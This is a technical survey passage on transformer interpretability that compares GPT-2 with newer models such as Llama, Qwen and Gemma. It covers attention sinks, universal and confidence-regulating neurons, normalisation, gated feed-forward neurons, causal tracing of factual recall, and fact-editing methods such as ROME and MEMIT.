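Attention weights must sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. One solution is to give each head an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 this way on about 2 billion tokens. It predicted text as well as an ordinary GPT-2 trained alongside it, but had no massive activations, and most of the attention went to the extra key. A version with the extra key and value fixed at zero still had massive activations.

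Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models of Llama's design, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. Comparisons between GPT-2 and newer models usually lack this kind of control. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the heads, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
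|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Plain GELU feed-forward layers, as in GPT-2 | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Normalisation before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

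Massive activations and attention sinks do not require gated feed-forward layers, because both also appeared with GPT-2's plain layers. Normalising both before and after each block made the massive activations much smaller but left the sinks in place. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 also normalise in both places, so they may have sinks with smaller outliers, though none of these experiments used a Gemma model.

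The gates follow a 2025 proposal by Qiu and colleagues. A gate multiplies a head's output, so the model can turn the head down when its output isn't useful, without needing an attention sink. A gate that doesn't respond to the input can't do this, which fits the small change it produced. Training also matters, since removing short contexts from the loss made sinks much rarer but made the largest activations ten times larger.

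These designs affect how researchers should read attention patterns. In GPT-2, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token is probably contributing little at that moment. In a gated model, a head may attend to a relevant word while its gate is almost closed, so researchers need to measure the output after the gate. Methods for removing sinks also depend on the design. For example, changing the query bias works in GPT-2, but Llama has no query bias.

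## Neurons, normalisation and gated feed-forward layers

Only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons have a close counterpart even in a second GPT-2 trained from another seed, so findings about particular neurons are unlikely to carry over to Llama or Gemma. But some types of neuron do recur. Researchers found neurons that adjust a model's confidence first in GPT-2 and later in Llama 2 and the first Gemma, so this mechanism works with RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm. Gated feed-forward layers make a bigger difference than the change in normalisation, because their neurons work differently from GPT-2's and several standard analyses have to be redone for them.

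### How many neurons recur between seeds

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five models that share the architecture of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. The models came from a replication of GPT-2 and differed only in their random seed. The team ran 100 million tokens through all five. They then used correlation, as in the SAE comparisons described earlier, to find the best match for each neuron of the first model in each of the other four.

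With so many candidates, some correlation will arise by chance. As a baseline, the team replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and repeated the search. A neuron's excess correlation is how much better its best matches are among real neurons than among mixtures:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with mixture $j$. If a neuron's correlations average 0.80 with its best matches and 0.25 with its best mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55.

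Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this figure was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is obviously right. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3 percent, qualified. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small, the model interpretability researchers have used most, was therefore the outlier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but that can't explain the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and neurons.

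The team compared models that differ only in their random seed to give neurons the best chance of matching. GPT-2 and Llama also differ in architecture and training data, so the share of matching neurons between them is probably lower still. The two models may still compute the same things, because a feature can be spread over several neurons. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba described earlier, SAE features matched far better than neurons did.

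The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Most were inactive on nearly all text and strongly active on a few kinds of input, such as a single word, plural nouns or places in Japan. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent at step 100,000 to 5.7 percent at step 300,000, and more than 80 percent of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions far more than zeroing the others, which is surprising because the others make up about 94 percent of the total. Another team should check this result.

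General patterns carried over to other models better than individual neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common through the second half of GPT-2 medium. In the last few layers, neurons that lower such scores became much more common. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But Pythia's feed-forward layers are ungated, like GPT-2's, so this doesn't show that the pattern holds in gated models.

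### Neurons that change a model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalised large weights, so a useless neuron's weights should have shrunk. Researchers proposed that the neuron works through the final LayerNorm, by making the residual stream vector longer.

Suppose that the final vector has length 10 and that the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 4. The softmax gives the leading token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})=0.98$. The neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3, at right angles to the first and in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}=20$. Normalisation now divides by twice as much, which halves the original part of the vector before it reaches the unembedding. The gap between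 the logits falls from 4 to 2, so the model becomes less confident in the leading token, whose probability falls to 0.88, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, the normalisation scale rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident. Many papers call such neurons "entropy neurons", after the standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.

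The mechanism requires residual-stream directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for them in GPT-2 small by ranking the directions of its 768-dimensional residual stream by their effect on the logits. The lowest-ranked dozen or so had almost no effect, and the confidence neurons wrote almost entirely in those directions.

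These neurons can protect a model from confident mistakes. One in GPT-2 small prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong, though it slightly worsened predictions that were already right. It was also active on repeated text, where the next word is easy to guess. When the team showed the model a 100-token passage twice and held the neuron at its average value from the first showing, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent.

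### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm, as shown earlier, subtracts a vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by learned weights $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. RMSNorm only divides and multiplies. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its formula is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

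The two divisors are related by $r^2=\sigma^2+\mu^2$, so they are equal when the mean is zero. Adding a long zero-mean vector at right angles to the original increases both divisors, so the confidence mechanism works the same way with either.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ when a neuron adds the same number to every entry. For example, adding 3 to both entries of (4, −4) gives (7, −1). With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, LayerNorm turns both vectors into (1, −1), because it subtracts the mean. RMSNorm turns the first into (1, −1) and the second into (1.4, −0.2). A neuron in Llama could therefore lower confidence by adding a constant to every entry, if the unembedding ignores that direction, but the same addition would have no effect in GPT-2.

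The bias $\beta$ makes a smaller difference. In GPT-2 it adds a fixed amount to each logit regardless of the vector's size, so only the rest of the logit halves in the example. RMSNorm has no bias, so the whole logit halves.

These neurons may have less effect in Gemma 2 and its successors, which also normalise the output of each feed-forward block. A very active neuron then can't increase the norm of that output, although it can still turn the output towards directions that the unembedding ignores. This follows from the formulas and still needs testing.

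### Confidence neurons beyond GPT-2

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting one final-layer neuron at a time to its average value and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held fixed. If a neuron works through normalisation, most of its effect should disappear in the second test. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 small did lose most of their effect, while 100 randomly chosen neurons had about the same effect in both tests.

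The team found confidence neurons in four other model families too, but normalisation accounted for different shares of their effect:

| Model | Normalisation | Feed-forward type | Share of effect through normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | plain | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | plain | about 80% |
| Pythia | LayerNorm | plain | about 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | gated | about 80% |
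| Gemma 2B (first generation) | RMSNorm | gated | about 40% |

Neither normalisation type nor gating explains the difference, because high and low figures both occur with each design. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that other details of architecture and training are responsible. They found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, increases the number of directions that have little or no effect on the unembedding's output.

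There is less evidence for newer models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for confidence neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, before and after post-training. They took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the most even effect on the logits. Most of the ten were the same before and after.

This rule always returns ten neurons, whether or not any of them regulates confidence, so the result doesn't show that the mechanism exists in Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues also conclude that these neurons can't explain why tuned models differ from base models in confidence. That goes further than their evidence, which concerns the neurons' weights. After tuning, the same neurons could still activate more strongly or on different text.

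### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If confidence neurons work through LayerNorm, removing LayerNorm should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, which differs from token to token, with a fixed average, leaving a linear operation. Replacing $\sigma$ everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one place at a time and trained the model a little further after each change.

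The loss rose only slightly. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, with a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm:

| Model | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

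An increase of 0.067 means the model gives the correct token about 6 percent less probability, as a geometric average. The largest model was less reliable on unfamiliar text. On the Pile, a more varied collection, a few sequences raised its average loss to 130.

The confidence neurons stopped working, as predicted. In the original GPT-2 medium, setting any of the three strongest to its average value changed the loss, but in the version without LayerNorm it made no difference. That version was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the disabled neurons explain only part of this overconfidence. Removing LayerNorm also made the first token's vector about as long as the others, yet attention sinks remained in 45 percent of heads, down from 55.

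The same models revealed a large error in direct logit attribution, the method, described earlier, of splitting a logit into contributions from each head and block. Let $x$ be the final residual vector, $c$ one head's output and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The head's true direct effect is the change in the logits when a researcher removes $c$ and normalises again:

$$W_U\,\text{LN}(x)-W_U\,\text{LN}(x-c)$$

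Direct logit attribution instead keeps the scale calculated for $x$ and applies it to $c$ alone. This leaves out how $c$ changes the scale for everything else in the vector. In the example above, it would attribute almost no effect to the confidence neuron, even though the neuron halved the gap between the two tokens.

For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49 percent of the average true effect (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent). Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, which also rescales the whole vector, so the method must make the same kind of error in those models, but the size of the error could be quite different.

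Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast way to approximate the effect of replacing one activation with another. Some researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of the method's errors. Other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause them.

Baroni and colleagues left newer models for future work, and the title of the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to small models. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) used a design closer to that of modern models, with RMSNorm, rotary embedding and gated layers. They trained these models from scratch on simple stories, gradually replacing normalisation with a fixed scaling. Removing normalisation everywhere except before the unembedding raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

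The method therefore works despite Llama's main design changes, at least in these models, which had at most 30 million parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that it may fail in models with billions of parameters, where activations can include much larger outliers. Their preferred version would also be less useful for studying confidence neurons because it keeps the final normalisation, through which those neurons act.

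### How a gated neuron differs from a GPT-2 neuron

A GPT-2 neuron computes $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ plus a bias from the residual stream and applies GELU to get its activation, which can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by this activation and adds the result to the stream, so it can add a large multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ but subtract only a small one.

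A gated neuron takes two readings and multiplies them. In the SwiGLU version, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists as standard in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and several other models, the activation is

$$a=\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU. The second reading has no such function applied to it, so it can be strongly negative and make the whole activation negative:

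| Gate reading | Second reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Its response also has a different shape. If the gate used ReLU, doubling both readings would quadruple an active neuron's output, so *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) describes such neurons as piecewise quadratic.

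Multiplication may also make single neurons harder to interpret. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared plain and gated layers of equal width in small models trained on modular addition, where a neuron's activity often follows one wave-like pattern. On a measure of how strongly each neuron's activity was concentrated on a single frequency, the plain layer averaged 0.443. In the gated layer, the average was 0.360 for the gate, 0.371 for the second reading and 0.220 for their product. A simple classifier could still recover the answer perfectly from the gated layer, so the information was present but less neatly divided among neurons. This comparison isolates the effect of gating better than one between GPT-2 and Llama could, but it used one seed and a toy task.

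### What studies of gated neurons have found

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. It compares the direction each neuron writes with the two directions it reads. An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. In the conditional versions, the gate reads a direction unrelated to what the neuron writes and controls whether the neuron acts. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model predicts a verb.

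There are two further classes of neurons. In one, the neurons write along the gate's direction, by an amount that depends on the second reading. In the other, they write in a direction that matches neither reading.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote roughly along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. More than 80 percent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models had many such neurons in their early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion in their last layers.

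In GPT-2, by contrast, the neurons that write against the direction they read are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organised quite differently. Their evidence supports a difference but doesn't establish that gating causes it, because the 12 models also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and normalisation. The evidence is also compatible with the finding that some neurons in GPT-2's last layers lower token scores, because Gurnee and colleagues identified those neurons by what they write, regardless of what they read.

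One finding from GPT-2 did carry over to the gated models. The cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output directions rarely exceeds 0.8 in absolute value in GPT-2, and it is usually well short of 1 in the gated models too. Even an enrichment neuron therefore adds something related to what it detects, rather than a copy of it. For example, it may detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin".

Many gated neurons detect one concept by reading the input along two directions. Suppose the gate reads along (1, 0), the second reading is along (0, 1), and the concept lies along (1, 1). The two reading directions are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept. The neuron's activation is strongly positive only when both readings are positive, so it responds to a narrower range of inputs than a neuron with one reading.

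The small negative outputs of GELU and Swish can matter too, though researchers often treat them as zero. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that usually removes the prediction "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once", the gate's value is slightly negative, and the neuron reinforces the prediction instead. This is one of six neurons they studied closely, all from the last layers and chosen because they seemed easy to interpret. The classification itself uses only weights, so it doesn't show how the neurons affect the model's predictions.

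A single neuron can still have several meanings in models with gated feed-forward layers. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language models to describe neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, lists up to three meanings per neuron.

### Which GPT-2 neuron analyses need redoing

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Negating both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of every activation but does not change what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Neurons that have the same function in two models could therefore have a correlation of −1, and Gurnee and colleagues' search for the highest correlation would miss the match.

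The word "active" also needs a new definition. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a Llama neuron as active when the gate's value is above zero, whatever the second reading is. A neuron can therefore count as active while adding nothing to the stream, so the paper's figures can't be compared with the share of GPT-2 activations above zero.

| Analysis used on GPT-2 | Change needed for a gated layer |
|---|---|
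| Reading the texts on which a neuron is most active | Read the strongest positive and the strongest negative cases |
| Counting how often a neuron is active | Use the size of the full product, ignoring its sign |
| Matching neurons between models by correlation | Ignore the sign of the correlation |
| Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes | Compare three directions instead of two |
| Classifying a neuron by whether it raises or lowers certain tokens' scores | Check the sign of its activation on the text in question |

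Experiments that set a neuron to zero or to its average need no such change, as long as the researcher replaces the full product, not just the gate. They directly measure the neuron's effect on the output, so the same test can compare neurons in GPT-2 and Llama.

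## Where models recall facts

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers contribute most to recalling a fact, acting at the last token of the subject's name. Researchers have since found the same location in Llama and Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, the earliest attention layers also have a strong effect, for reasons that are still unclear. Fact editing, a method based on the GPT-2 finding, also works in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but the best layers to edit differ between models.

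### Causal tracing on one sentence

The finding comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to GPT-2 XL. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The researcher stores all its activations and notes the probability of "Seattle".
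2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites an activation at one token and layer with its clean value. The later layers then run normally.

If the probability recovers in the third run, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on. Its indirect effect is the size of the recovery:

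$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer, and averaging over many facts, gives a map of where recall happens.

Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The average probabilities of the right answer were:

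| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% |
| Corrupted | 8.5% |
| Feed-forward outputs restored at the last subject token | 15.0% |
| Attention outputs restored at the last subject token | about 10.1% |
| Attention outputs restored at the last token of the prompt | 16.5% |

At the last subject token, the average indirect effect was 6.6 percentage points for feed-forward blocks and 1.6 for attention. The feed-forward effect peaked around layer 17 of 48. Attention had its largest effect at the end of the prompt, around layer 32.

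The last subject token is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks at this token take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. Individual facts can differ from this average pattern. For a prompt about who made Windows Media Player, restoring activations at "Windows" mattered more than restoring them at "Player".

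A further test, called severing, checks whether the restored information must pass through a particular kind of block. The researcher restores the residual stream at the last subject token in one layer, but holds the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect. Doing the same with the attention outputs caused no similar loss.

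### Early attention in GPT-J

Signs of a different pattern appeared before anyone tested Llama or Qwen. Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), both from the research group EleutherAI. Feed-forward blocks at the last subject token again had a large effect, but attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

They suggested two explanations. Attention might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or the models might have to gather the subject's name in one or two layers because they have fewer layers (28 and 44) than GPT-2 XL.

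Their follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), favoured the second explanation. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J and again found a strong early attention effect. Severing attention did not shift the curve of effects across layers, but severing the feed-forward blocks greatly reduced the effects in the early layers. They concluded that early attention probably combines the pieces of the name, and that the feed-forward blocks then recall the fact.

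### Seventeen models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison so far in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They tested 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations. For each model, they sampled 100 facts that it completed correctly.

The first test, restoration (described above), showed the familiar effect in the early feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, attention in the earliest layers had an unusually large effect.

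The second test was severing, applied to the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much the indirect effect fell:

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, and Qwen looks almost the same as Llama. Two of the three tests therefore give conflicting results for Qwen.

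Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates attention's role, because information can reach a token by other attention routes when one is blocked. They give more weight to their third test, knockout, which sets the attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measure what share of the 50 most probable output tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early attention greatly reduced this share in Qwen, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B the large drop came from knocking out early feed-forward blocks.

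The knockout result doesn't show that Qwen's attention layers store facts, because early attention may only put the subject's name together. Removing that attention would then leave the feed-forward blocks without a recognisable subject to look up. This would also explain why restoring early attention helps, since it delivers the clean name, and why severing the feed-forward blocks removes most of the effect, since they hold the fact.

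Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no pieces to combine. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in the GPT models, so combining name tokens can't be the whole explanation. However, attention sinks may also affect this result, because Qwen has no start marker and its sink can fall on the subject when the subject comes first.

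The model families also differ less clearly when all the models are considered. Early attention contributed noticeably in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect, but knocking out early attention caused a large drop. Across the Qwen family, restoration showed effects in both attention and feed-forward blocks. Results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation of Qwen were inconsistent.

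The DeepSeek models don't count as a separate family, because each is a Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on text from its own R1 model. They are still useful for testing the effect of further training. They mostly kept the restoration pattern of the model they started from, so the difference between Qwen and Llama was probably present before DeepSeek's training.

### A second look at Llama and Qwen

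Park and Jo (2026) come closest to a replication, though they were studying a different question. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, they traced the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as a baseline for comparison with models that generate text by filling in blanks. They used many more facts than Choe and colleagues, at least 835 for Llama and 676 for Qwen.

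In both models, the main early site was in the feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. Qwen also had a secondary early effect in attention. Park and Jo divided the facts into thirds by the model's confidence and measured how much of the probability lost to noise came back after restoration at this site. Peak recovery across the thirds ranged from 65 to 86 percent in Llama and from 69 to 77 percent in Qwen.

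This supports the finding that early attention is more prominent in Qwen, but not the stronger claim by Choe and colleagues that attention replaces feed-forward blocks as the main site of recall. The GPT-2 finding therefore partly holds in Qwen2.5, with an additional attention effect.

Both comparisons depend on noise, which may exaggerate the original finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. The feed-forward peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and the clear peak near layer 16 almost disappeared with replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike its training data.

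The amount of noise also affects the results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that with slightly less noise than in the original experiment, a model can still recover the right answer. Choe and colleagues and Park and Jo both scaled the noise to each model's embeddings, but the same multiple may do more damage in one model than in another. Repeating the comparison with subjects replaced instead of noised would show how much of the difference between Llama and Qwen depends on noise. The ten-layer window also makes the models harder to compare, because it covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of Qwen2.5-7B, so it locates the effect less precisely in Qwen.

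### Architecture as an explanation

The title of the paper by Choe and colleagues calls it a cross-architecture analysis, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have nearly the same architecture. Both use rotary embeddings, RMSNorm, gated feed-forward layers and grouped-query attention. Choe and colleagues compared several remaining properties and found none that separated the two groups:

| Model | Feed-forward width | Attention heads in total | Vocabulary | Main site according to Choe and colleagues |
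|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | early feed-forward |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | early feed-forward |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | early feed-forward |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | early attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | early attention |

Neither width nor number of heads separates Llama from Qwen, because the two Llama models are the narrowest and the widest of the four, and their head counts fall between those of the two Qwen models. Vocabulary size separates the groups in this table, but Llama's is much closer to Qwen's than to GPT-2's. Training data, training settings and smaller design details remain possible causes.

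Park and Jo's results show that changing the training objective is not enough to produce Qwen's additional early attention effect, and that a model can keep this effect through a large change in training. They tested LLaDA, which has Llama-style transformer blocks but was trained from scratch to fill in masked words, with every token able to attend to the whole text. Its main early site was still in the feed-forward blocks at the last subject token, although the effect there was weaker and more spread out than in Llama. LLaDA did not show Qwen's attention effect, but Dream did, after learning the same kind of task starting from Qwen2.5's weights.

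None of these experiments covers Qwen3.5, whose early layers are mostly recurrent and so have no attention to restore or sever.

### Editing facts in newer models

Meng and colleagues used their finding to develop ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model's weights. ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are a key $k$, and the vector the block adds to the residual stream is the value $v=Wk$.

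To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher first records its key $k_*$, averaged over several contexts. An optimisation then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps limit the damage to other memories. Some damage is hard to avoid when keys overlap. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and another landmark's key has the same length as $k_*$ and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, the edit changes that landmark's value 60 percent as much as it changes the Space Needle's.

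Gated feed-forward layers also end in a matrix of this kind, so the formula applies unchanged to Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A later method, MEMIT, spreads edits over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. In the follow-up paper, Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, and the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases.

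Both methods work on newer models. Park and Jo used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once, after which Llama-3-8B produced the new answer for 494 of them and Qwen2.5-7B for all 500. These figures may be slightly too high, because Park and Jo chose the layers using the same facts. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, edited 1,000 facts one at a time in Llama-3-8B. The new answer became more probable than the old one for every fact, and for 98 percent when they rephrased the prompt.

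Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared GPT-2 XL with two newer models using a corrected version of ROME. They chose one layer per model with a gradient-based method. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are for a standard set of questions called zsRE:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited question | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
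| New answer to a rephrased question | 0.815 | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Unrelated answers preserved | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| New answer when editing random layers | 0.854 | 0.958 | 0.820 |

The edits succeeded about as often in Gemma 3 as in GPT-2 XL but disturbed more unrelated answers. In Llama-2, editing random layers worked almost as well as editing the chosen one.

The layers used for editing differ between models, both by number and by share of depth. The table below gives the usual layers for the older models and Llama-2, as listed in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), and the best four-layer ranges that Park and Jo found for the other two. Layer numbers start at zero.

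| Model | Layers edited | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13–17 of 48 | 29–38% |
| GPT-J | 3–8 of 28 | 14–32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4–8 of 32 | 16–28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1–4 of 32 | 6–16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–10 of 28 | 29–39% |

Yoon and colleagues found that layer 1 was best in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, so the usual range for Llama-2 may be a poor choice. Researchers working on a new model should test its layers instead of copying settings from GPT-2.

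Causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing on 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. The editing method ROME had an average score above 96 percent for producing the new answer at every layer tested except the last. Datta and colleagues found the same problem in Gemma 3, where the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.68 on a set of biographies and the best single layer scored 0.85.

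Successful editing is therefore weak evidence about where a model recalls a fact. Park and Jo's 500 successful edits don't prove that Qwen stores facts in its feed-forward blocks. Choe and colleagues advised that editing in Qwen should target attention more than feed-forward blocks, but they ran no editing experiments, and Park and Jo's results weaken that advice. In GPT-J, where tracing also found an effect in early attention, MEMIT worked considerably worse on attention than on feed-forward blocks.

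Most of these tests use short, simple facts. In CounterFact, the dataset behind many of the editing results, 98 percent of the new answers are a single token under Llama 3's tokenizer. Park and Jo found that the success rate for four-token answers was 9 to 18 percentage points lower than for single-token answers in GPT-2 medium, Llama-2 and Llama-3. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) used more complex facts about events and found that most methods that change weights did poorly on Llama models even after one edit.

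Editing many facts is difficult in both older and newer models. In Llama-3-8B, Yoon and colleagues found that larger batches of edits did more damage to neighbouring facts. In GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to ten successive edits but was deteriorating by 32.

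## Induction heads and the indirect object circuit

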